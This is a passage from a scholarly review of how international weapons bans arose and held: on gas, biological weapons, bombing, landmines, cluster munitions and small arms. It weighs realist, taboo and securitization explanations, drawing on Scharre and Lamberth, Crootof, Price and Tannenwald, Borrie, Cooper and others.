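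States first limited bombing in 1899, when they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons were inaccurate and of little use. By 1907 aircraft were flying, and several parties to the first declaration, including France, Germany, Japan and Russia, did not ratify its renewal. Britain, which had stayed out in 1899, now wanted the ban because it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy. The 1907 conference also forbade the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns, but did not define what counted as a defence. Jurists drafted fuller rules in 1923, including a ban on bombing to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them.

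When war began in 1939, bombers could not reliably hit military targets without also hitting the homes around them. Hitler initially refrained from ordering attacks on British cities. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to fear of retaliation, since he had little regard for the law. The restraint broke down after German aircraft hit central London by mistake and Britain responded in kind.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that limits on submarines and aircraft might have succeeded if states had banned these weapons entirely. A complete ban would have been easier to keep, because no captain or pilot would have had to decide which targets were lawful. But states had already rejected such bans. Britain had proposed to abolish submarines, and in 1932 the American government proposed to abolish bombing aircraft. Others opposed both ideas, partly because the weapons looked valuable and partly because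 some delegates expected that countries could convert civil aircraft into bombers, so diplomats wrote complicated rules of use instead.

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how people can coordinate without talking. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. The station was no better a meeting place than many others, except that each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such an obvious solution a focal point.

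Enemies in wartime also want to know where the other will stop, but they can hardly negotiate. Schelling used poison gas as an example. "No gas" is an obvious place to stop, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, against whom and on what occasions, and each side may answer in its own favour. Any limit short of zero also makes a breach harder to recognise. When bombs fell on central London, the British could not tell a navigation error from a change of policy, but under a complete ban on bombing, any bomb would have been a breach.

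Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on a whole weapon have largely held, while rules that allowed submarines and aircraft to attack some targets but not others failed. They also note exceptions to this pattern. The Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union contained elaborate counting rules, but only two governments had to agree on them and the rules applied in peacetime. The mine and cluster munitions treaties look absolute because their drafters put the exemptions into the definitions.

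This seems to conflict with Crootof's view that narrow bans do best. She suspects that more states would have ratified the 1907 declaration on balloons if it had not also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". But a narrow ban can still be absolute within its scope, as the laser protocol is.

A narrow ban can leave loopholes. The 1899 gas declaration covered only projectiles, so when Germany released chlorine from canisters in 1915, it claimed to have broken no rule. Armies now routinely fire tracer rounds and small grenades that technically violate the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets because they weigh less than the 400 grams it specified. But armies have mostly kept to the declaration's purpose and do not commonly use bullets meant to explode inside a person. Scharre and Lamberth infer that a ban on a weapon that does not yet exist should specify what the weapon is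 for, because its technical details will change.

### Do states ban only useless weapons?

Realists, who hold that states care above all about power and security, explain this whole record more simply, by how useful each weapon is to states. Crootof quotes M. W. Royse, who wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Royse observed that at The Hague they kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes but gave up inefficient bullets and "perfectly useless" balloons. On this view, the humanitarian language in treaties has no real influence on which weapons states ban.

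Later history gives the realists a good deal of support. The balloon ban lapsed in practice as soon as flying became useful in war. Watts thinks the bans on undetectable fragments and on chemical and biological weapons may owe as much to the weapons' ineffectiveness as to the suffering they cause. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than any of these, but the states that own them have kept them.

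One reply is that some banned weapons were plainly useful. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Expanding bullets are also hard for Royse to explain. He called them inefficient, but he was writing nearly thirty years after the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, insisted in 1899 that his army needed them in colonial wars because ordinary bullets did not stop attackers. Britain accepted the ban by 1907, largely out of concern for its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. A realist can explain why the other powers voted for the ban in 1899, since the bullets mattered mainly to Britain, but this does not explain why Britain later accepted it.

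Usefulness also depends on what else an army has and whom it expects to fight. Japan had tens of thousands of soldiers with guns in the 1590s, and over the following century it all but stopped making them. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the new Tokugawa government moved the gunsmiths to one city, put them on salaries and ordered hardly any guns. It never formally outlawed firearms. The policy lasted some 250 years because Japan had no serious enemy at home or abroad. England, by contrast, restricted guns to the rich in 1523 but dropped the restriction twenty years later, when it went to war with France.

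A weapon's usefulness is partly a matter of judgement, so campaigners have learned to argue about it. Watts observes that recent campaigns publish detailed studies of how badly a weapon performs, including the share of cluster bomblets that fail to explode. A defence ministry can therefore come to see less military value in the same weapon during a campaign. Governments that have never owned the weapon are probably easier to convince than armies that have trained with it for years.

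The realist claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that states seldom give up a weapon they believe they need and cannot replace. Even this claim is circular unless researchers judge a weapon's usefulness by evidence from before the ban, such as budgets, war plans and what officers told their governments. That evidence would often show that officials disagreed, as British officials did over expanding bullets.

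### How much the lists can predict

Crootof draws her eight factors from nine kinds of weapon or warfare: crossbows, aerial bombardment, submarines, nuclear weapons, cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. With nearly as many factors as cases, some combination of factors will fit almost any pattern of successes and failures. Watts's list has only a few more weapons and mostly overlaps with hers. Scharre and Lamberth include ancient Hindu texts that forbade poisoned and barbed arrows, but concede that nobody knows whether warriors obeyed.

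Another problem is that Crootof took her cases from the bans that other writers commonly cite, which leaves out weapons that hardly anyone tried to prohibit, such as the machine gun. A study of attempted bans can help explain why some fail, but it cannot show why nobody tries to ban most weapons. The cases are also not independent. The chemical and biological bans both grew out of an old aversion to poison, and the mine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty easier to achieve, so each pair provides less evidence than two independent successes would.

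The researchers also knew how each case had ended when they scored it. Watts's treatment of poison shows how this can affect the result. His criteria imply that poison should resist regulation, because assassins used it to disrupt the social order, yet states banned it early. He responds that poison was disruptive politically but perhaps not militarily. The distinction is reasonable, but he might not have drawn it if the ban had failed. He acknowledges such difficulties and accepts that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may outweigh a weapon's technical features.

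The scores can also depend on when a researcher assigns them. A researcher who judged the limits on bombing in 1945 would have called them a total failure. But in 1977 states agreed on detailed rules for attacks on land targets, including attacks from the air, that addressed the old concern for civilians under bombardment.

Forecasts are a fairer test. Crootof wrote in 2015 that a ban on nuclear weapons "still seems out of reach", and two years later most of the world's states adopted one. By her definition it is still not a success, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. She also predicted that states were unlikely to agree on a successful ban on autonomous weapons, and Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a specific treaty was unlikely in the immediate future. No such treaty has followed. But most proposed bans fail, so anyone who always predicted failure would have a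 good record too. Correctly predicting that states would ban a particular weapon would be more impressive.

The lists are least helpful in explaining when a ban succeeds. Governments rejected Sweden's modest proposal on blinding lasers in 1988, then accepted a ban in 1995, after the weapon had come onto the market and the United States had changed its position. A blinding laser would have caused the same injury in both years, and the Swedish proposal drew much the same line as the later protocol.

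## How did chemical and biological weapons come to be prohibited?

States banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had one. They ignored the ban in the First World War and renewed it in 1925. In the Second World War they mostly kept to it, although every major power had stockpiled gas. The weapon's technical features alone cannot explain this sequence, because armies became less willing to use gas even as chemists made it deadlier.

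### The gas bans of 1899 and 1925

The Hague Declaration of 1899 covered only gas projectiles. It applied only in wars between parties and ceased to bind them as soon as an outsider joined the fighting (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Britain did not join until 30 August 1907, according to a diplomatic note in its foreign ministry's archive (FCDO, 1907).

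Germany fired gas shells at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops in January 1915, with no effect either time. Then, on 22 April 1915, it released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters near Ypres in Belgium, and the French troops in its path fled. Germany argued that canisters were not projectiles. Harold Tennant, a British war minister, rejected this reading in the House of Commons the following month, saying, "Obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, 1915). Britain released chlorine itself a few months later. By the end of the war the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths from gas at about 90,000, less than one per cent of all those killed.

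Opinion on gas was divided after the war. General Amos Fries, the head of the American Chemical Warfare Service, called it a weapon that "civilized nations should not hesitate to use". His service was fighting for its survival, and chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs against foreign competition. In the United States and Britain, both lobbies told the public that future gas attacks would be catastrophic and that the country had to prepare, although gas was easier to defend against than most other new weapons. Price and Tannenwald argue that these warnings went largely unchallenged because opponents of gas were spreading the same scenarios.

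The campaign backfired by reviving interest in a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an absolute ban on first use instead. He would have settled for less if others had resisted, but they didn't. Delegates thought they were only repeating the Hague Declaration and a clause of the Versailles peace treaty, and that armies could keep preparing for gas warfare. France never ratified the Washington treaty, so it never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol three years later.

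In securitization theory, the gas lobby's campaign counts as a national securitizing move. The public accepted that gas was a grave danger, but many people drew the opposite conclusion from the one the lobby wanted. The lobby still won a partial victory in the United States, where the Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol until the 1970s. Senator David Reed objected that the protocol would force American soldiers to bayonet and machine-gun enemies whom gas could have disabled for an hour.

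### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Historians usually give three reasons why armies hardly used gas on the battlefield between 1939 and 1945: each side feared retaliation, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald accept all three but argue that the fear and the unreadiness depended on the abhorrence. Armies were unready because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation does not explain the restraint by itself, since the same governments feared firebombing but still bombed each other's cities.

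Price calls the abhorrence of gas a taboo and argues that states labelled gas illegitimate before they had evidence of what it could do. The 1899 Hague declaration allowed diplomats in 1922 and 1925 to present a new ban as an existing rule. Without it, he thinks, they would probably not have agreed, and armies might have come to treat gas as ordinary ammunition. He also gives chance a large role, since nobody at The Hague foresaw these effects.

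Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to military usefulness. In 1915 generals hoped gas might end the stalemate in the trenches, but by 1939 they knew it would not change the result of a battle. Britain planned to meet a German landing with explosives on the beaches and to save its gas for ports the enemy had occupied, where dockworkers would have no masks. Using gas first would only have brought gas in return. On this view, the 1925 treaty helped but was not decisive.

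This explains restraint between well-equipped armies better than it explains why neither side dropped gas on cities, where people had little protection. Scharre and Lamberth explain the restraint over cities with Schelling's idea that "no gas" was an obvious place for both sides to stop. But it was obvious partly because diplomats had spent decades treating gas as a separate kind of weapon, so the explanation depends on some of the history that Price describes.

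Price and Tannenwald's best evidence is restraint towards enemies who could not retaliate with the same weapons. They point out that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. They say that Japan posed no threat of retaliation. This seems too strong, because Japan had gas and used some in China. The United States also considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan, so the taboo was hardly absolute in 1945.

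Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China, and Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s. A deterrence theorist would say this happened because the victims could not retaliate. Price and Tannenwald say governments saw the ban as a rule for wars among "civilized" nations, and they quote the Italian claim that Ethiopia was not worthy of that rank. Both explanations fit these cases, so the wars in Korea and Algeria are a better test. There, stronger powers did not use lethal gas, even though their enemies had none and many Europeans and Americans still regarded those enemies as less civilized. By then the norm seems to have restrained governments somewhat even when they had no retaliation to fear.

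### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments also changed how they defended their use of gas. In 1915 Germany argued that chlorine was no crueller than shellfire. Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s but admitted this only in the last year of the war, and then claimed to support the general prohibition. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended an exception for a country fighting for its territory, and told Europeans that they were "living on a civilized continent". Governments no longer argued that gas was humane, which Price and Tannenwald take as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

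The Geneva Protocol still let states keep gas, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up enormous stocks during the Cold War. In 1990 they agreed to destroy most of these stocks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. It required parties to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by a new international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). American chemical manufacturers, whose predecessors had promoted gas in the 1920s, supported the treaty even though it opened their plants to inspection.

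Several Arab governments objected that the convention did not cover Israel's nuclear weapons, and Egypt still refuses to join. They had adopted the category "weapons of mass destruction" from the countries that wanted to disarm them, and asked why it should apply only to weapons that poorer states could afford. Price and Tannenwald note that few of these governments defended the use of gas. They mostly wanted to extend the stigma to nuclear weapons.

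### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Poland proposed adding "bacteriological methods of warfare" to the 1925 protocol, when armies had hardly begun to develop such weapons. During and after the Second World War, the United States built a large biological weapons programme in near secrecy. It stockpiled agents that cause anthrax, tularaemia and other diseases, and released supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco to see how a real attack would spread.

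Most of the scandals that drew attention to the programme involved chemical weapons. In 1968 nerve agent drifted from an army test in Utah, and thousands of sheep died. A television documentary followed in February 1969, and in July *The Wall Street Journal* reported an accident with a chemical bomb on Okinawa. The Japanese government had not known that such weapons were stored there. Members of Congress who had known almost nothing about the programmes began to hold hearings. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for a review in April. President Richard Nixon said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that there had been no such review in over 15 years.

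Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, supplied the main argument against biological weapons. He had organised a petition by thousands of scientists in 1966, and he knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson told senators that germs were too unpredictable to be useful to a country with nuclear weapons. Nixon's scientific advisers agreed, and added that the weapons were hard to store and took days to make anybody ill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, replied that the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons and that the United States, without its own, might have to answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. When the National Security Council met on 18 November 1969, only their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued for keeping biological weapons.

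Nearly everyone at the meeting wanted to keep chemical weapons. Laird had already told his staff to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together and he worried that people who opposed germ weapons would turn against gas as well. The minutes of that staff meeting are listed in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the U.S. State Department, began by abolishing the term. It renounced every method of biological warfare and limited biological research to defence, though this could include any offensive research needed to design defences. The order kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

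Nixon gave up biological weapons, even though the accidents had involved gas. Public anger probably forced the review, and Nixon told the council that "the public relations aspect is very important", but he followed his advisers' view of what the country needed when choosing which weapons to give up. Officials then could not agree whether toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, counted as chemical or biological weapons. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970.

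President Nixon could renounce biological weapons without waiting for a treaty because his advisers thought that nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack whether or not the Soviet Union gave up its own biological weapons. A treaty would also have taken longer. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in the summer of 1969, but the Soviet Union wanted the same agreement to ban chemical weapons, which the United States would not accept. The Soviet government dropped this demand in 1971, and states signed the Biological Weapons Convention the following year.

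### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Inspections would also have been difficult, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons, and a laboratory can quickly grow a new stock from a small sample. The United States had less reason to insist on inspections because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever others did.

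The Soviet Union signed the treaty while building a larger biological weapons programme, much of it hidden in civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the programme as a violation that the convention failed to detect and that defectors exposed. The main defectors were Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the American programme continued in greater secrecy. The United States had destroyed its stockpile but had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow.

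After these revelations, governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators said inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and of American defence research. Many other governments thought imperfect inspections were better than none. That autumn someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. At the review conference in December, the American delegation nevertheless proposed ending the negotiations. The United States took the threat of biological attack more seriously than ever, but it responded by funding vaccines, detectors and research at home.

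### Were these bans securitizations?

Nathan Sears counts biological weapons as a partial success for macrosecuritization. Nixon publicly warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations, and great powers then outlawed the whole class of weapon in a convention whose preamble contains the phrase "for the sake of all mankind". The success was only partial because they created no means of verifying compliance, and one of them cheated on a huge scale.

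Others think states gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary from an American think tank, describes them as easy to make but unpredictable and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. Its claim that almost no one has ever used them is overstated, since Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War. The weapons were also not obviously useless to the United States. According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the American programme, Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work.

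Wheeler made the usual case for matching a rival's arsenal. It failed because the United States already had a more reliable way to threaten the Soviet Union, which made biological weapons superfluous even though they worked. If they had been the only available answer to the Soviet programme, Wheeler would probably have won the argument despite Nixon's warning about epidemics. The surviving records of the debate deal mostly with military value and public relations, which suggests that the claim about humanity helped to justify the decision more than it helped to cause it.

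The gas bans of 1899 and 1925 do not look like successful securitizations of a threat to humanity, because delegates agreed to them believing that little was at stake. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention fits that description better. Governments accepted foreign inspectors at military sites and private factories, which they normally refuse. Iraq's gas attacks had made the danger vivid, but the United States and the Soviet Union had also stopped treating each other's arsenals as an emergency. The treaty therefore resulted partly from desecuritization between the two main owners of chemical weapons and partly from alarm about other states.

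### How the bans have held

The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons in July 2023. Syria's civil war had already shown that states can also hold undeclared ones. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observes that gas provoked an international response that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes and said that "the world set a red line". The British Parliament refused to take part, and Congress never voted. Russia then arranged for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile.

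Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, published that October, that the gas attack in Syria had reinforced the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and governments widely condemned the use of gas. The denials do suggest that the Syrian government expected consequences if it admitted responsibility. But international investigators later blamed it for further attacks with sarin and chlorine, including one in Douma in 2018. If both restraint and denied violations count as support for the taboo, only an open defence of using gas could count against it. A fairer reading is that governments still professed to reject gas, but the stigma did not protect Syrian civilians from a ruler fighting for survival. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined.

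The evidence from Ukraine mainly concerns tear gas, which the convention forbids in warfare. OPCW laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples that Ukrainian authorities had collected near the front line in 2024, but the organisation did not say who had used it. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies the accusations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

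Parties to the biological convention still have no comparable laboratory findings to debate. The convention's annual budget in 2019 was about $1.4 million. In December 2022 the parties set up a working group that could discuss compliance and verification, the first serious attempt since 2001, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. That December, Giordano (2025) wrote in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that the governance of biological weapons was falling behind the technology. By the end of the year the parties had not agreed on any verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, and its decisions will need consensus.

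## Were landmines and cluster munitions banned because they were presented as a threat?

Military powers blocked bans on landmines and cluster munitions in the CCW, which works by consensus. Each time, a smaller group of states negotiated a ban outside it, which led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Campaigners for both bans talked mostly about injured civilians. Scholars disagree about whether that counts as securitization, and about whose interests the bans served.

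### The mine ban

In the 1970s and 1980s, armies and guerrillas laid mines across Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola that stayed live long after the fighting had moved elsewhere. Surgeons and aid workers were the first to see the injuries. Duygulu Elcim's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting* (2015), traces the campaign to a 1991 report in which Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights called mines "blind weapons" because they strike soldiers and old women gathering firewood alike. The next year, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the aid organisation Medico International founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. It claimed that about 80 per cent of the people killed or maimed by mines were civilians, and that 200 million mines might lie in at least 64 countries. Researchers later questioned these figures, but by then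 leading newspapers had taken up the cause.

The campaign also shifted the burden of proof. Under the general law of war, a critic had to show that an army had used a weapon indiscriminately or caused excessive harm in a particular case. Campaigners added up the harm from all mines over decades and asked armies to show that the weapon was worth it. A 1996 ICRC study of 26 conflicts, prepared by a retired British brigadier, found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Few governments concluded that mines were useless, but Richard Price, whom Duygulu Elcim quotes, writes that many decided that "their military utility is outweighed by their humanitarian costs".

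The parties to the CCW met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen its protocol on mines. Any of them could block a decision, and they agreed only that anti-personnel mines must be detectable and, outside marked and guarded areas, must destroy themselves after a time. In October 1996 Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted to go further. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote a draft, and a core group that included Norway, South Africa and Mexico gathered support for it.

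The final talks took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines it packed together with anti-tank mines. Under the CCW's consensus rule it could have blocked an agreement that lacked these terms, but in Oslo the other governments could refuse them, and did. The United States withdrew its proposals, and 122 countries signed the treaty without it that December.

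### Cluster munitions and "unacceptable harm"

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Over a town, the bomblets hit whatever is below, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, dates the first attempt by states to prohibit them to 1974. For the next three decades, the CCW and the conferences before it ignored or dismissed the problem. Campaign groups formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in November 2003, after the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

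In the summer of 2006 Israel fired as many as four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last three days of its war with Hezbollah. United Nations deminers estimated that up to a million had not exploded. That November, the CCW's members still could not agree to negotiate any restrictions. Norway started a separate process, and 46 governments declared in Oslo in February 2007 that they would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

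The wording attracted governments that hoped to keep some of their stocks, because nobody had settled which models caused unacceptable harm. Under the method that followed, which Borrie calls "define-and-ban", the draft began with a broad ban and governments had to make a case for any exemption they wanted. Several armies relied on the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuse, which they believed failed about 1% of the time. Norwegian researchers and deminers who examined strike sites in Lebanon put the failure rate there at around 10%. Britain, which had fired M85s in Iraq and wanted to keep them, gave them up in the last days of the talks.

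The United States stayed out of the negotiations but lobbied its allies, warning that a ban would make it hard for them to fight alongside American forces. According to Borrie, diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks support the view that American officials manufactured this problem to slow the ban. The allies took the warning seriously enough to insist on an article that lets parties join operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. On 30 May 2008, 107 countries adopted the convention in Dublin, 15 months after the Oslo declaration.

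Talks on a weaker agreement continued in the CCW until late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, rejected the draft because they thought it would undermine the stricter standard. This time the consensus rule helped the supporters of a ban.

Borrie conducted nearly 90 interviews and took part in both sets of talks, which gave him unusual access and perhaps some sympathy for the campaign. He still finds limits to the campaigners' influence, and thinks governments agreed on what "unacceptable harm" meant only late in the process. Many officials changed their minds, some repeatedly, about how reliable and useful the weapons were and how badly they hurt civilians. None of these questions concerned the survival of a state or nation.

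### Whose interests did the bans serve?

Duygulu Elcim says that the mine campaign desecuritized mines, Neil Cooper says that it securitized them further, and Margarita Petrova says that the campaigners did some of both.

Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, starts from Rita Abrahamsen's idea of a continuum between normal politics and existential threat. He argues that mines, cluster munitions and small arms moved further towards the threat end, a shift he calls "extra-securitization", while the trade in major conventional weapons and related dual-use technology moved towards ordinary commerce. The West's Cold War committee for controlling exports to communist countries closed in 1994, and the arrangement that replaced it was much looser. In Cooper's view, attention to a few disreputable weapons went together with weaker regulation of the arms trade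 as a whole.

Cooper also rejects the popular account in which ordinary citizens forced humanitarian concerns on reluctant governments. He argues that the bans succeeded because they fit the language that Western governments were already using to justify humanitarian interventions and new high-tech weapons. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 suggests how this could work. NATO governments said that they were protecting civilians, and that precise weapons let them do so with few mistakes. NATO also dropped cluster bombs in that war, which undermined the claim, so a government that gave them up could make it more convincingly.

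*Arms Control for the 21st Century*, by Cooper and David Mutimer, goes further and describes arms control since the attacks of 2001 as a form of "global counter-insurgency" aimed at rogues, rebels and terrorists. That description fits measures to keep rifles from rebels better than it fits the mine treaty, which required France, Italy and Britain to destroy their own stocks.

Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, gives the campaigners much more credit. She argues that they desecuritized the use of force by moving decisions about it from a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate. In her account, they at the same time securitized particular weapons and made human beings, rather than the state, the referent object.

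"Immanent critique" means judging a practice by the standards its defenders claim to follow. Armies said they obeyed international humanitarian law and took care to spare civilians. Campaigners accepted the law, collected evidence of what the weapons did, and asked governments to explain why this differed from the armies' claims. They could do this without opposing war itself, which would have lost them the support of most governments and many soldiers. Petrova thinks the resulting treaties restrained American policy and damaged its legitimacy. She therefore disagrees both with realists, who say states ban only useless weapons, and with critics who think the bans made American power more respectable.

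The treaty text gives Cooper some support. The cluster munitions convention exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Only advanced industries, including German, French and Swedish firms, made such weapons. But the same limits outlaw the main American high-tech model, which releases 40 submunitions. Its manufacturer, Textron, had promoted it as a more humane bomb, but announced in 2016 that it would stop making it. American officials also lobbied against the ban, which they would have had little reason to do if it had mainly served American methods of war.

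Cooper could reply that he is writing about a way of talking that many liberal states shared, and that some of them joined the ban and went on fighting beside the United States. This helps explain why Britain or Canada, which had other weapons and no invasion to fear, could accept the ban, but the pressure that Petrova describes is needed to explain why Britain held on to the M85 until the last days of the talks. Cooper's claim about the wider arms trade is harder to judge, since governments had commercial reasons to relax export controls in the 1990s and might have done so without any campaign against mines.

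Scholars disagree over labels largely because they define security differently. If a threat to individual civilians is enough, the campaigns made securitizing moves. The mine ban is poor evidence for securitization under the Copenhagen School's definition, which requires a claim that a collective body faces destruction and that emergency measures are justified. Campaigners compared mines to weapons of mass destruction, but their coordinator, Jody Williams, insisted that mines were "a humanitarian, not an arms control issue". Duygulu Elcim thinks that avoiding the language of security helped, because governments could no longer dismiss the subject as a military matter on which doctors and deminers had no standing.

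### Do campaigns that use security language do better?

To find out whether security language helps in general, Duygulu Elcim compared 38 international campaigns on health, the environment, human rights, weapons and other subjects. She recorded whether each campaign presented its issue as a security problem (a "security frame") and how far it got in putting the issue on the international agenda, winning public commitments from governments and getting those commitments carried out.

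Four of the five campaigns that used a security frame at the agenda stage succeeded (80 per cent), compared with 23 of the 33 others (70 per cent). At the commitment stage, four of eight securitized campaigns succeeded (50 per cent), compared with ten of the 24 others (42 per cent). These differences are too small to mean much, because if one more securitized campaign had failed at either stage, the order there would have been reversed.

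Duygulu Elcim counts both bans as campaigns without a security frame, which Cooper would dispute. If they were reclassified as security-framed, the gap at the agenda stage would widen to 86 against 68 per cent, but the figures for commitments would barely change, at 50 and 41 per cent.

She then examined nine campaigns closely. Eight formed pairs on related subjects. She added the ninth, on people displaced within their own countries, as an example of limited success without security language.

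| Campaign | How campaigners and officials presented it | Result, as Duygulu Elcim classes it |
|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | Health, development and human rights, later also security | More successful |
| Maternal mortality | Health, human rights and development | More successful |
| Climate change | Environment, later also security | More successful |
| Climate refugees | Human rights and security | Less successful |
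| Child soldiers | Human rights and humanitarian | More successful |
| Sexual violence in conflict | Human rights and humanitarian, later also security | Less successful |
| Landmines | Humanitarian | More successful |
| Small arms | Human rights and humanitarian, later also security | Less successful |
| Internally displaced people | Human rights and humanitarian | Less successful |

In 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS in Africa as a matter of peace and security, the first time it had treated a disease this way. Governments made fighting the epidemic one of the Millennium Development Goals, but they did the same for reducing deaths in childbirth, which campaigners had never called a security threat. Duygulu Elcim concludes that presenting an issue as a security threat works like any other framing: it can attract allies and donors, but only in favourable circumstances. These include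 visible injuries to innocent people, a short causal chain from the injury to whoever is responsible, a well-coordinated network and good political timing. The mine campaign had all of these. Calling climate refugees a security problem did not shorten the long and disputed causal chain behind their displacement.

She chose the nine cases for their contrasts, so the number of successes among them doesn't show how often security language works. Such language may also sometimes be a result of a campaign's difficulties, since the climate campaign adopted more of it after governments had failed to act on their commitments. The comparison does show that a campaign can succeed without a security frame and fail with one.

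### Small arms

Small arms such as pistols, rifles and machine guns do most of the killing in civil wars, and few weapons have a better claim to be a security problem. Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, wrote in 2000 that they could well be called weapons of mass destruction because of the carnage they caused. In 1999 more than a hundred organisations had formed the International Action Network on Small Arms, hoping to repeat the success of the mine campaign. They began with humanitarian arguments, noting for example that more than 40 Red Cross workers had been killed in Chechnya and Rwanda alone in the 1990s. As the issue moved into UN negotiations, it became mainly a question of security and illegal trafficking. A UN conference in 2001 produced a programme of action that is not legally binding.

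Duygulu Elcim blames the poor result partly on the network, which was less centralised than the mine campaign. The network also faced organised opposition from gun owners' groups, which could appeal to a right to bear arms and had better access to important delegations. No comparable public movement defended landmines.

A more basic obstacle was that every police force and army uses small arms, so campaigners sought controls on their spread and misuse, and hardly anybody proposed a complete prohibition. The case therefore cannot show that security language prevented a ban, but it does show that governments can agree that a weapon threatens security and still regard it as indispensable. It is also a problem for Cooper's account, because he thinks all three kinds of weapon were extra-securitized, yet only two were banned.

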